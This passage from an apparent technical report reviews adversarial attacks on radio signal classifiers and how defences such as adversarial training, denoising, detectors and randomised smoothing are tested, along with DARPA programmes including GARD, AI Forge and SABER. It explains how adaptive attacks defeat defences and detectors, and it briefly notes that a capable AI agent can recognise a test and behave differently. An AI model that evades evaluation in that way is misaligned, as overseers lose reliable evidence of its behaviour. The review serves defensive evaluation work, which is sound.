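The better labels recovered about a third of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. The gain was smaller in simulated fading, where clean accuracy rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent and accuracy under attack stayed at about 47 per cent. The attack used seven gradient steps in both training and testing, so a longer search might find more errors.

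### Cleaning the signal first

A cleaning network sits in front of the classifier and tries to remove the perturbation. Liu and colleagues, whose accuracy figures appeared earlier, train one by mixing a clean signal $x$ with random noise $n$:

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,n.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the clean signal. The network learns to recover $x$ from mixtures at every noise level. In use, it receives a signal that may have been attacked and a value of $t$ that the defender chooses. A lower $t$ makes it treat the signal as noisier and change it more.

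The choice of $t$ affects accuracy far more for unattacked signals than for attacked ones. The table gives accuracy at an SNR of 10 dB, with projected gradient descent attacks at the weakest and strongest settings tested.

| $t$ | Clean signals | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 38.6% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 37.1% |
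| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 34.1% |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.85. Compared with 0.90, this lowers clean accuracy by ten points and raises accuracy against this attack by three to four. It also does worse against several other attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's. They chose the setting by weighing clean accuracy against accuracy under attack, so they had already seen some attacks, although they describe the choice as made without information about the attack.

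The cleaning network took 1.21 hours to train on one graphics card, against 14.68 hours for adversarial training, because it learns from clean signals and random noise and never has to compute an attack. Its accuracy on clean signals was 70.0 per cent, also higher than that of adversarial training, which works out at about 63.5 per cent. The training times do not include the extra computation needed in use, when every received signal has to pass through the cleaning network before classification.

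### Refusing signals that look altered

A detector is meant to withhold an answer when something looks wrong, without changing the signal or the classifier. *Conformal Shield* (2024) applies conformal prediction, a statistical method, to detect attacks on modulation classifiers. It criticises earlier defences as "open-book" because they relied on the defender knowing which attack was coming.

Conformal methods avoid that assumption by relying only on clean signals. Suppose a defender sets aside 999 clean recordings and scores each for strangeness, such as by how unsure the classifier is about it. If 14 of them are at least as strange as a new signal, the new signal's rank, counting itself, is 15 out of 1,000, or 1.5 per cent. A defender who flags everything below 2 per cent will wrongly flag no more than about 2 per cent of clean signals, whatever the classifier's design.

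This lets the defender set the false-alarm rate in advance, and it takes little computation. The rate is guaranteed only while new clean signals resemble the recordings, so a ship's detector may flag many clean signals when the ship enters a different harbour. The method also doesn't guarantee that any attack will be caught. A detector that measures the classifier's uncertainty would miss a perturbation that makes the classifier confidently wrong. Where attacks are rare, most alarms may be false, as with deceptive emitters.

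### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. The defender makes many copies of a signal, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise drowns out small perturbations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

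can change the winner. The symbols are:

- $R$, the certified radius. A perturbation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so $R^2$ is an energy.
- $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the signal.
- $p_A$, the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer to a noisy copy, or a figure that this probability is known to exceed.
- $p_B$, the probability of the runner-up, or a figure that it is known not to exceed.
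- $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$.

With two possible answers, the formula comes from the worst case, in which the boundary between them is straight and the perturbation moves the signal directly towards it. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the signal must lie 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from that boundary. Any shorter perturbation leaves most of the copies on the correct side. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be enlarged without knowing more about the classifier, because for any longer perturbation some classifier with the same two probabilities would change its answer.

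The proof makes no assumption about the design of the network, which is a real advantage. What it covers in radio is much less impressive. Take a window of 128 I/Q samples, which is 256 real numbers, with a total energy of 1. Let $\sigma=0.01$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. Then

$$R = \frac{0.01}{2}\,(1.2816+1.2816) \approx 0.0128.$$

The certificate covers perturbations with an energy of up to $R^2\approx0.000164$, about 38 dB below the signal. The added noise has an energy of $256\times0.01^2=0.0256$, about 16 dB below the signal. The classifier therefore has to tolerate noise more than 150 times as powerful as any perturbation it is certified against.

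The perturbation that illustrated the 2018 attack had one per cent of the signal's energy, which put it 20 dB below the signal. Covering it with the same two probabilities would take $\sigma=0.078$, which makes the added noise about one and a half times as powerful as the signal. Few classifiers would still give one answer 90 per cent of the time with that much noise. Even a classifier that managed 99 per cent would need noise only 3 dB below the signal.

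With 1,024 samples, the gap between noise and guarantee grows from 22 to 31 dB, because noise is added to every number while the formula for $R$ stays the same. But the longer window also gives the classifier more symbols, so it can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about larger photographs. In their tests, the certified share fell from 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 to 12 per cent at a radius of 3, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67 to 44 per cent.

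#### The vote in a modulation classifier

Kim and colleagues added smoothing to the modulation classifier that they had attacked through a simulated channel. During training, they added copies of each example with a little noise. With ten copies and a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier became more accurate at every perturbation strength they plotted. Smoothing normally reduces accuracy, and they attribute the exception to the small training set, which had fewer examples than the network had weights. Heavier noise, at $\sigma=0.01$, improved accuracy against strong perturbations but reduced it against weak ones. Using more copies made the classifier more robust but lengthened training.

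For the certified version, Kim and colleagues used 20 noisy copies of each received signal and $\sigma=0.001$. The classifier abstains unless a statistical test shows that the most common answer leads by more than chance would explain. They describe two signals that used a 64-point grid and that an attacker had perturbed. The attacker had made the first look like a 16-point grid, and the classifier identified 14 of the 20 copies correctly. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 11.5 per cent of the time, so at 95 per cent confidence the classifier abstained. With only two different answers among the copies, it needs 15 of the 20 to agree. The attacker had made the second look like eight-phase keying, but the classifier identified all 20 copies correctly, and Kim and colleagues call this result certified.

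The certificate gives 95 per cent confidence that the winning answer is the most common one for noisy copies of the received signal, but it doesn't establish that the answer is correct. If a perturbation had pushed the signal well into the region for eight-phase keying, the model might have classified all 20 copies that way, and the wrong answer would have passed the same test.

Kim and colleagues don't report a radius within which the defence is guaranteed to hold, but their settings allow an estimate. Even a unanimous vote of 20 shows only that $p_A$ is at least 0.86, at 95 per cent confidence. If the window has an energy of 1 and $\sigma$ applies to each of its 256 numbers, the radius is about 0.0011, which covers perturbations at least 59 dB below the signal. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise is only 10 dB below the signal. The defence may well help against such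 attacks, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

Voting also multiplies the computation needed for each decision. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes estimate that, on a small device, one of their Wi-Fi sensing networks would take 1.12 milliseconds per decision and a second network would take 446 milliseconds. Running 20 copies one after another would take about 22 milliseconds on the first network and nearly nine seconds on the second.

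Their study is also useful because it measured certified accuracy and accuracy under attack on the same task, recognising human activities in a laboratory dataset. Networks with smoothing gave answers that were both correct and certified 82.1 per cent of the time, but under an attack 10 dB below the signal they were right only 28.6 per cent of the time. The two figures are compatible because the attack was much stronger than any the certificates covered. A buyer who saw only the certified accuracy would overestimate how well the networks withstand such an attack.

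Adversarial training did better than smoothing on that dataset, with 36.3 per cent accuracy under attack, but worse on one recorded in homes and offices, with 9.0 per cent against 22.5 for smoothing. These are averages, and results differed enormously between the five networks. Clean accuracy after adversarial training was 95.2 and 84.4 per cent, so the heavy loss seen in modulation classification isn't inevitable. For recognising people rather than activities, the study reports higher accuracy under attack than without it, 99.9 against 95.8 per cent in one case. An attack shouldn't raise accuracy, since the attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so the two scores probably don't measure the same thing.

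### Attacks designed for the defence

A fixed attack is the same whatever the defence, while an adaptive attack takes the defence into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the stated rules, such as a cap on power. If the defender then changes any part of the defence, the tester has to start again.

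A small example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose a signal consists of two numbers, and the second is always zero in clean signals. The classifier computes $x_1+3x_2$ and labels the signal "radar" if the result is positive. The defence resets the second number to zero before classification. The clean signal (0.15, 0) gives 0.15, so the classifier labels it "radar". The attacker may add a perturbation of length 0.2.

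| Attack | Signal on arrival | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (0.087, −0.190) | −0.48, wrong | 0.087, right |
| Adaptive | (−0.050, 0) | −0.05, wrong | −0.05, wrong |

The fixed attack follows the classifier's gradient and spends most of its power on the second number, which the defence discards. The adaptive attacker knows the defence discards it and puts all its power into the first. The defence still fully protects a signal at (0.5, 0), which the fixed attack would defeat without it. But testing with only the fixed attack would make the defence appear to protect both signals.

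Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen published defences, mostly for image classifiers, and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what had been claimed. Most added no robustness. Nearly all of the original studies had tried an adaptive attack, but the attacks were inadequate. Some studies reused, unchanged, an attack that had broken an earlier defence. Others left a cleaning step out of the attack's calculation, or set the attack to maximise a quantity that had little to do with causing errors.

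Another cause is a defence that hides the gradient. One of the thirteen keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input then switches many units on or off, so an attack that follows the gradient fails, although inputs that cause errors may be close by. An attacker can instead estimate a direction from the model's final outputs alone, or replace the component that hides the gradient with a smooth approximation while computing the gradient. For a defence that adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise.

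Adaptive attacks also defeat detectors. Tramèr and colleagues beat several by choosing a clean input of another class and searching for a perturbation that made the attacked input look the same as the clean one inside the network, so the detector had nothing unusual to find. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs a different one. A proof of robustness offers some protection, but the 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* also lists attacks on certified defences. Such an attack must use a perturbation larger than the certified radius or exploit something else that the theorem doesn't cover, so it doesn't refute the proof.

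### How the radio defences were attacked

Adversarial training is the easiest of these defences to test properly. It adds no separate component, so an attack computed on the finished weights already accounts for the defence. Maroto and colleagues ran such an attack in 2021, using 20 gradient steps in testing and seven in training. This is a reasonable adaptive test, though repeating the search from different starting points would make it stronger.

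*A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tests its ensemble against three attackers with incomplete knowledge of the receiver. The first didn't know the design of the network, the second didn't know whether the receiver classified I/Q samples or their frequency content, and the third knew neither. A real enemy may know as little, but the test measures how much secrecy helps, and one captured receiver could end that secrecy. Kim and colleagues describe no attack that averages over the noise in their smoothing defence's vote, although that is the obvious adaptive attack.

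An adaptive test could weaken the cleaning network more than any other defence. Liu and colleagues used a good range of seven attacks, but they don't describe computing any of them through the cleaning network and the classifier together, and their results suggest that they didn't. At $t=0.70$, accuracy was slightly higher under the weakest attack than on clean signals. A difference of one or two points may be chance, but an attacker who could see the whole system should be able to lower accuracy substantially. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and is meant to be harder to resist than any single one, also did less harm at the chosen setting than plain projected gradient descent.

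This would explain why the cleaning network did so well against the Carlini and Wagner attack and DeepFool, scoring about 60 per cent. Both attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the altered signal ends up just across the decision boundary, and almost any further change could push it back. The comparison with adversarial training may also be unfair. If the team computed the attacks on the adversarially trained classifier itself, the attacks were tailored to that defence but not to the cleaning network.

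An adaptive test would be easy to add, because the cleaning network is an ordinary neural network that processes each signal once, so software can compute a gradient through it. The existing results could also be scored more strictly without running new attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting a signal as safe only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool a different half of the signals, no signal is safe, even though each attack looks only moderately harmful on its own. By that standard, the cleaning network's score at the strongest settings can't exceed the 22.8 per cent it achieved against the most damaging attack.

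Testers of radio defences need to specify the limits on the attacker as carefully as they design the attack. When Gopalakrishnan and Hailes imposed physical limits on an attack against one undefended network, its success rate fell from 98.4 to 30.3 per cent and its computing time per signal rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds. An adaptive test without such limits may reject a defence that would hold against real transmissions, but a test whose limits describe the channel badly will pass a defence that a real transmitter could beat.

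### GARD and Armory

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme tried to make this kind of testing routine. DARPA (2021) says in *DARPA Open Sources Resources to Aid Evaluation of Adversarial AI Defenses* that existing ways to test defences were few and lacked rigour. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built a set of tools and released them publicly. Programme manager Bruce Draper took the idea from cryptography, where designers publish their systems and invite others to break them.

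The central tool is Armory, a software testbed. A researcher supplies a defence, and Armory runs it against known attacks in a prepared scenario, so another team can repeat the test and compare results. Researchers can also vary the scenario to see whether the defence still works. The attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an older library that GARD extended. The library covers evasion and poisoning, as well as attacks that copy a model or extract information from it.

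DARPA's main finding is that developers often believed a defence would work against a broad range of attacks, then found that it failed after even a minor change to the attack. This fits the experience of Tramèr and colleagues. Google Research therefore contributed a set of deliberately broken practice defences. Each represents a common idea, and researchers learn to evaluate defences by working out why these fail.

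The practice defences matter because a library of known attacks is a fixed test. Researchers can use Armory to reject a weak defence quickly and to show that two teams measured the same thing. But a defence that survives every attack in the library has still not been tested against an attack tailored to it. Someone has to study the defence and design that attack by hand, and the testbed can then run it repeatably.

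No scenario in the announcement involves radio signals, and the only dataset it describes, APRICOT, covers physical patches that fool object detectors. Many of the library's methods should also work on a modulation classifier, since a window of I/Q samples is an array of numbers, like an image. The tester would have to supply the channel, a limit on transmitted power and, for a transmitter hiding its own signal, a check that the intended receiver can still read the message.

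## DARPA's AI Forward initiative, 2023

In 2023 DARPA started AI Forward, an initiative on AI that armed forces can trust. Its public documents on the initiative describe two workshops and three short research projects on conversation with AI systems, teams of people and AI, and scientific discovery. They describe no tests of learned models in simulated electronic warfare, although DARPA also funded the 2016 signal classifier, the Colosseum emulator and GARD's tests of defences.

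### The AI Next campaign, 2018

AI Forward followed AI Next, a much larger campaign that DARPA announced in September 2018, with more than $2 billion for some 50 new and existing programmes, according to DARPA's *AI Next*. A longer description, DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, divides the work into five areas. One of them, "Adversarial AI", concerns three weaknesses: changes to an input that would never fool a person can fool a learned model (evasion), an enemy can corrupt the training data (poisoning), and the software is open to cyber attack. Evasion and poisoning both apply to signal classifiers, though DARPA gives no radio example. It mentions electronic attack only as history, noting that remotely controlled machines proved vulnerable to it.

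The AI Next campaign relied partly on AI Explorations, a scheme DARPA announced in July 2018 to fund risky ideas. DARPA aims to start each project within three months of the call for proposals. Researchers then have 18 months to show whether the idea is feasible, which is long enough to develop a method or a prototype but leaves little time to build and test military equipment. AI Next has since ended, but AI Forward kept the scheme.

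### Two workshops

DARPA (2023) announced AI Forward on 24 February 2023 and named three research thrusts:

- foundational theory, to work out what AI systems can and can't do and to set limits on particular systems;
- AI engineering, to make systems behave as planned in real use as well as in the laboratory;
- human-AI teaming, to make systems that work well alongside people of varied backgrounds.

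The announcement calls lower training costs and better resistance to adversarial attacks "equally important".

Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, explained the engineering thrust by comparing AI development to bridge building in DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’*. Bridge builders can work out from the load and span which beams will hold before they build. He said AI developers work more like someone who builds a bridge, drives trucks over it, and rebuilds it differently each time it falls down.

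Most adversarial tests of signal classifiers fit his description of trial and error, because the tester runs some attacks and sees whether the model fails. The certified radius from randomised smoothing is closer to a bridge builder's calculation, but for radio signals it covers only very weak perturbations.

The first workshop took place online from 13 to 16 June 2023 and the second in Boston from 31 July to 2 August. About 200 people from companies, universities and government attended in all. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, who directed the office, describes how the workshops ran. Government AI experts chose the participants from written applications, and DARPA allowed no observers. Participants wrote ideas on sticky notes, starting from prompts such as "Wouldn't it be great if", and sorted them into groups. Small teams then asked what would make an idea possible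 or impossible, while other participants were assigned to challenge them. The participants reduced about 800 ideas, many overlapping, to 35, which they described in three-page white papers and ten-minute videos.

According to Fisher, the three most popular themes were aligning AI with human intentions, describing social norms and human values, and defending against the "weaponization" of values. Another popular theme was detecting, mitigating and anticipating AI-enabled attacks. Other ideas included better ways to evaluate AI systems and AI that can run with few resources in the field.

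### Three AI Explorations

In October 2023, Fisher said that DARPA was about to launch three AI Explorations, one more than it had planned. On its website, DARPA describes three projects as informed by the AI Forward workshops, which matches her number.

**Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT)** studied when an AI system should slow a conversation down so that people don't accept its answers uncritically. DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* includes the question "Have you explored other options?" among its examples of such "friction". The planned software would track the assumptions on each side of a conversation, assess the consequences of possible actions, and prompt the user to think again where necessary. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Better Slow than Sorry* that conversation without friction encourages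 uncritical reliance on AI.

**Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT)** studied how to use simulated people to evaluate human-AI teams. According to DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, generative AI would create a varied set of simulated people, and researchers would watch them work with an AI system on tasks that resemble military operations. The researchers would measure how many tasks the team completed compared with a baseline, and how the AI adapted to the simulated people's behaviour. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Industry asked for modeling and simulation* (2024) reported the call for proposals in January 2024. Bennet's *DARPA Issues RFI for Human-Machine Teaming Research Opportunity* (2024) described two phases, a feasibility study and a proof of concept.

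**Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci)** studied whether an AI agent could act as an "autonomous scientist" that proposes and refines hypotheses and experiments. DARPA's *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery* suggests new materials and computing architectures as possible uses, and lists the project as complete. Companies could receive up to $1 million, according to Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered ‘autonomous scientist’ to help researchers* (2023).

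EMHAT comes closest to simulated testing, although it simulates people rather than radio signals. It has much the same problem as a radio emulator, because its results depend on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones. An attack on the AI can make that problem worse.

Suppose an operator working alone identifies 70 per cent of signals correctly. With an AI system, the operator corrects the answers they notice are wrong and accepts the rest. The table uses invented numbers to show the team's accuracy when the operator notices half of the AI's errors and when they notice a tenth.

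| | AI alone | Operator notices half of its errors | Operator notices a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| Under attack | 40% | 70% | 46% |

If the simulated operators notice half of the errors but real ones notice only a tenth, the simulation overstates the team's accuracy by 8 percentage points without an attack and by 24 with one. The AI also appears harmless under attack in the simulation, when real operators would do much better without it. FACT's questions are meant to make people notice more errors, so the two projects could in principle inform a test of this kind, though neither project's page proposes one.

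### Electronic warfare in the public record

DARPA's pages on AI Forward and its three projects mention no simulated EW test, signal classifier or deceptive emitter. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025) and *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025), which acknowledge funding from FACT, are about AI systems that collaborate with others, not EW. A search found no papers that credit EMHAT.

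A web search for AI Forward together with electronic warfare and radio terms also found no contract or paper connecting them. It did find two other DARPA programmes. SABER red-teams military AI, and DARPA (2025) includes electronic warfare in its scope. BAE Systems won its 2018 contract under the Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems programme, more than four years before AI Forward began. The search did not cover contract databases, and no public search can establish whether classified work exists.

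A DARPA project that combines AI with radio is not necessarily part of AI Forward. Fisher said in 2023 that roughly 70 per cent of the agency's programmes involved AI in some way. She also said that every programme manager could use the workshop material to develop new programmes. The workshops may therefore have influenced a later EW programme, but this would be hard to trace unless the link were acknowledged, as it is for the three AI Explorations.

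### The connections that do exist

The aim of building systems that work outside the laboratory applies to electronic warfare. When Kim and colleagues simulated a channel, the 2018 attack lost most of its effect at low power, and the Army contest's deep networks did badly on unfamiliar signals. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* repeats the aim but gives no way to measure whether a system meets it.

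While applications to the workshops were open, DARPA (2023) also advertised a podcast with Fisher on "trustworthy AI for adversarial environments". DARPA's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2023), a general call for research proposals from Fisher's office, describes the main research challenge as defining and creating trustworthy AI, including AI that can withstand attacks by skilled, well-resourced opponents. It says that the office will use AI Forward to explore new directions. An enemy's electronic warfare unit would count as such an opponent, but the call sets out a broad ambition for the office and is not evidence that any test took place.

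The workshop theme of AI-enabled attacks overlaps only partly with adversarial testing. In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI against any kind of target, while an adversarial test attacks a learned model, such as a signal classifier, with or without AI. The spectrum-poisoning attack by Sagduyu and colleagues is both, because the attacker trains a network to predict when another network will transmit. A jammer that follows a fixed rule against a learning radar attacks AI but doesn't use it. Fisher gave no examples of the attacks participants had in mind. A few months before the workshops, Turek gave the examples of automated phishing and websites full of disinformation, which use AI but target people.

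### AI Forge, 2026

DARPA later set out a more detailed research agenda on attacks against AI. Its announcement *AI Forge* (1 June 2026) launched a joint programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF). The accompanying report, also titled *AI Forge*, lists 15 research challenges for universities, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. It traces them to the US government's AI Action Plan and to a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The report does not present the programme as a continuation of AI Forward.

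NSF describes adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its integrity and intended performance under deliberate attack from "a thinking adversary". The table lists DARPA's five challenges in this area. DARPA's report doesn't mention radio or electronic warfare, so the last column adds a radio example for each.

| Challenge | What DARPA asks for | A radio example |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised training data | Limits on how far tampered data can influence a model, and tests that reveal a backdoor even if nobody finds the tampered data | Training recordings of an opponent's own transmissions |
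| Adaptive adversaries | Defences that detect probing and respond to it during use | A jammer that learns from a radio's choice of channels |
| Groups of AI agents | Ways for a group to keep working when an enemy controls some of its members | False reports of spectrum use from a captured radio |
| Models that keep learning | Ways to distinguish an attack from an ordinary change in the data, and to remove harmful inputs without retraining from scratch | False sensor readings while a radio retrains |
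| Credible benchmarks | Common measures of performance under adaptive attack, with realistic assumptions about the attacker | Defences scored only against fixed attacks |

The fourth challenge may be particularly difficult in electronic warfare. DARPA argues that periodic retraining is often too slow and that the benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks. Suppose a missile battery's radar starts to use a new pulse pattern. The classifier should learn the pattern if the change is permanent, but ignore it if the battery sends it for a week only to corrupt the classifier and then returns to the old one. The recordings from that week could be identical in both cases, so no method that examines only the recordings can tell them apart. The classifier's operators would need other evidence, such as a photograph of the site or a record of what the radar did next.

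For the fifth challenge, DARPA wants testbeds that turn the findings of red teams into standard, repeatable evaluations. This would address the weakness of comparisons in which each team chooses its own attack and power limit. Repeatability conflicts somewhat with the use of adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues found must be tailored to each defence. A benchmark could standardise the attacker's knowledge, power and computing time but leave the design of the attack open.

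A related challenge in the report's part on control is whether a test predicts performance in use. DARPA says today's fixed benchmarks don't do this credibly for AI agents, partly because a capable agent can learn that it is in a test and behave differently. It asks for "interventional" tests, in which the tester deliberately disrupts the surroundings and observes how the system fails. Spectrum tests with a jammer already work roughly this way. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a talk by the programme's manager, also lists testbeds for interventional testing among the programme's answers to attacks.

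AI Forge has published no research results. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that runs the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Projects last 12 months, so the first can't finish before late August 2027. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. The first round capped each project's budget at $1.5 million.

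The work must also qualify as fundamental research, which normally means researchers can publish the results. A university could propose a project on signal classifiers under these rules, but it would probably have to use synthetic or civilian signals, because most recordings of military radars are secret.

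## From simulated results to claims about fielded equipment

AI Forge raises the question of whether a test predicts performance in use, as does nearly every result on attacked radio models. A navy that buys a signal classifier wants to know its fielded robustness, meaning how well it keeps working in real use against an opponent trying to make it fail, but the test team can usually offer only a record of simulated runs. A failure in that record can be strong evidence about the real equipment, but a record with no failures is much weaker evidence.

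### What a simulated failure proves

Suppose a simulated jammer makes a ship's classifier label a missile radar as a fishing boat's. The real ship has the same weakness if a real jammer could deliver that signal and if the simulator accurately models what caused the error.

Engineers can often check the first condition by calculation. Suppose the jammer's perturbation has to reach the ship 10 dB below the radar's signal. The radar is 40 kilometres away and radiates an effective 10 megawatts towards the ship (transmitter power multiplied by the antenna's gain). The jammer is 80 kilometres away, so its signal weakens four times as much and it needs an effective 4 megawatts. An aircraft with a 1-kilowatt transmitter and an antenna gain of 100 radiates an effective 0.1 megawatts, which is 16 dB too little. The attack is impossible for that jammer at that distance, though not for one much closer.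 It also needs very little extra power if the missile battery's own radar adds the perturbation.

To test a suspected cause, the team changes it and leaves everything else alone. For example, Colosseum holds each channel constant for a millisecond, so an attack that relies on this should stop working once the channel drifts smoothly. If it does, the team has found a fault in the emulator rather than in the classifier. The most convincing check is to send the attack to real equipment, as Gazit and colleagues did with their drone detectors, although their trial covered only a few metres.

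If the team finds no failure in simulation, a different search might still find one. Many published defences survived the attacks their designers tried and then failed against better attacks.

### Three hundred runs without a failure

Statistics can turn a clean record into a number. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

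$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99 per cent. If the true rate were higher, such a result would occur less than one time in twenty. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The runs have to be independent, and simulators make it easy to produce runs that aren't. A team might run ten scenarios 30 times each and change only the random noise. If the noise rarely affects the outcome, those 300 runs carry about as much information as ten. With no failures in ten independent runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 26 per cent.

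A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to conditions drawn the same way as in the test, whereas an opponent chooses some of the conditions. The table shows invented failure rates for a classifier facing a jammer with two tactics.

| | Calm sea, 70% of days | Rough sea, 30% of days | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tactic, 99% of test runs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusual tactic, 1% of test runs | 10% | 60% | 25% |

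Across the whole test, the failure rate is 0.25 per cent, and the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is 47 per cent. A team could correctly report a failure rate "below 1 per cent", but an opponent who knew about the unusual tactic would use it every time and succeed on 25 per cent of attempts, or 60 per cent if they waited for rough weather.

In symbols, let $f_{a,c}$ be the failure rate for tactic $a$ in weather $c$, $q_a$ the share of test runs that use the tactic, and $w_c$ the share of days with that weather. The test estimates the first of these quantities, and an opponent who can't wait for the weather gets the second:

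$$\sum_a q_a \sum_c w_c\, f_{a,c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_a \sum_c w_c\, f_{a,c}.$$

Giving every tactic its own 300 runs would have exposed this one, but that works only for tactics the tester has already listed. To find others, the team has to search, for example by training a jammer against the frozen classifier. Each run then depends on earlier ones, so the formula no longer applies. A clean result from a search is still useful, but the team should report it as a search and state the attacker's access to the model, its power limit and the number of runs.

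### What the National Academies found in 2023

The US Air Force asked a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to test systems that contain AI. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of its report, the committee found that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to get in a deployed Air Force system with ordinary protections. It judged benchmark datasets inadequate for simulating operational attacks. It also found that defences built against known attacks don't work against new ones, and that the effects of attacks on people who work with AI were poorly understood.

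The judgement on benchmarks fits radio research, where many attacks and defences use the RadioML datasets. The finding about access is only partly reassuring because, as the committee notes, an attacker can compute an attack on a more accessible model and then use it on the target. Sadeghi and Larsson did this with their substitute network. The committee also wants the Air Force to extend "zero trust" security to AI systems, so that every user, device and data source has to prove its identity. This would protect training data and stored models, but an EW receiver also has to process signals from sources it can't authenticate, such as enemy radars.

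The committee recognizes that no team can try every possible trigger for a backdoor, so it suggests that testers make the model fail through a simulated backdoor attack and check whether a separate monitor detects the failure. This measures how good the monitor is, but it can't show that the model has no other backdoor. The committee is less careful about robustness, treating a system as robust if it passes a set of deliberate variations in weather, noise and signals. Passing shows only that the system can handle those variations.

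The committee also quotes the Defense Department's January 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, which requires tests under realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the developers have minimised the probability and consequences of failure. The quoted passage sets no numerical threshold for that confidence, so testers still have to decide how many runs are enough and who chooses the conditions.

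The committee recommended that the Air Force fund research on how much performance a model loses when its developers make it more resistant to attack. It wanted the research to cover operational conditions and both known and novel attacks. Maroto and colleagues had already measured a large loss for modulation classifiers, but on a benchmark dataset.

### SABER

In March 2025 DARPA opened Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme on the gap between laboratory attacks on AI and real operations. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories where they controlled all the data and could see inside the model. Such results don't necessarily show how well the attacks would work in a military operation. The programme page, DARPA's *SABER*, describes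 the operational risks as largely unknown.

SABER's targets are vehicles that drive or fly themselves, not EW equipment. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes two exercises. In one, a red team playing the adversary tries to slow a ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, the red team tries to make rotary-wing drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. The models under attack interpret data from the vehicles' sensors. The ground vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, laser ranging and radar, and the drones probably only cameras and thermal sensors.

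The ground vehicle may come from RACER, a DARPA programme on off-road driving. A prospective bidder assumed so in a question in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and DARPA's answer didn't correct it. RACER's vehicles finished their final operational tests by January 2026, after driving over rough country without satellite navigation or prepared maps, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). If the vehicle does come from RACER, the red team will be attacking a system that has already done well in demanding terrain.

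#### Electronic warfare as a means of attack

The red team combines physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and EW methods. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told potential bidders at a briefing that no earlier work had combined all four. His slides from that briefing, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), mark eight points where an attacker could interfere with a drone's AI, from the landscape in front of its camera to the database of its training images.

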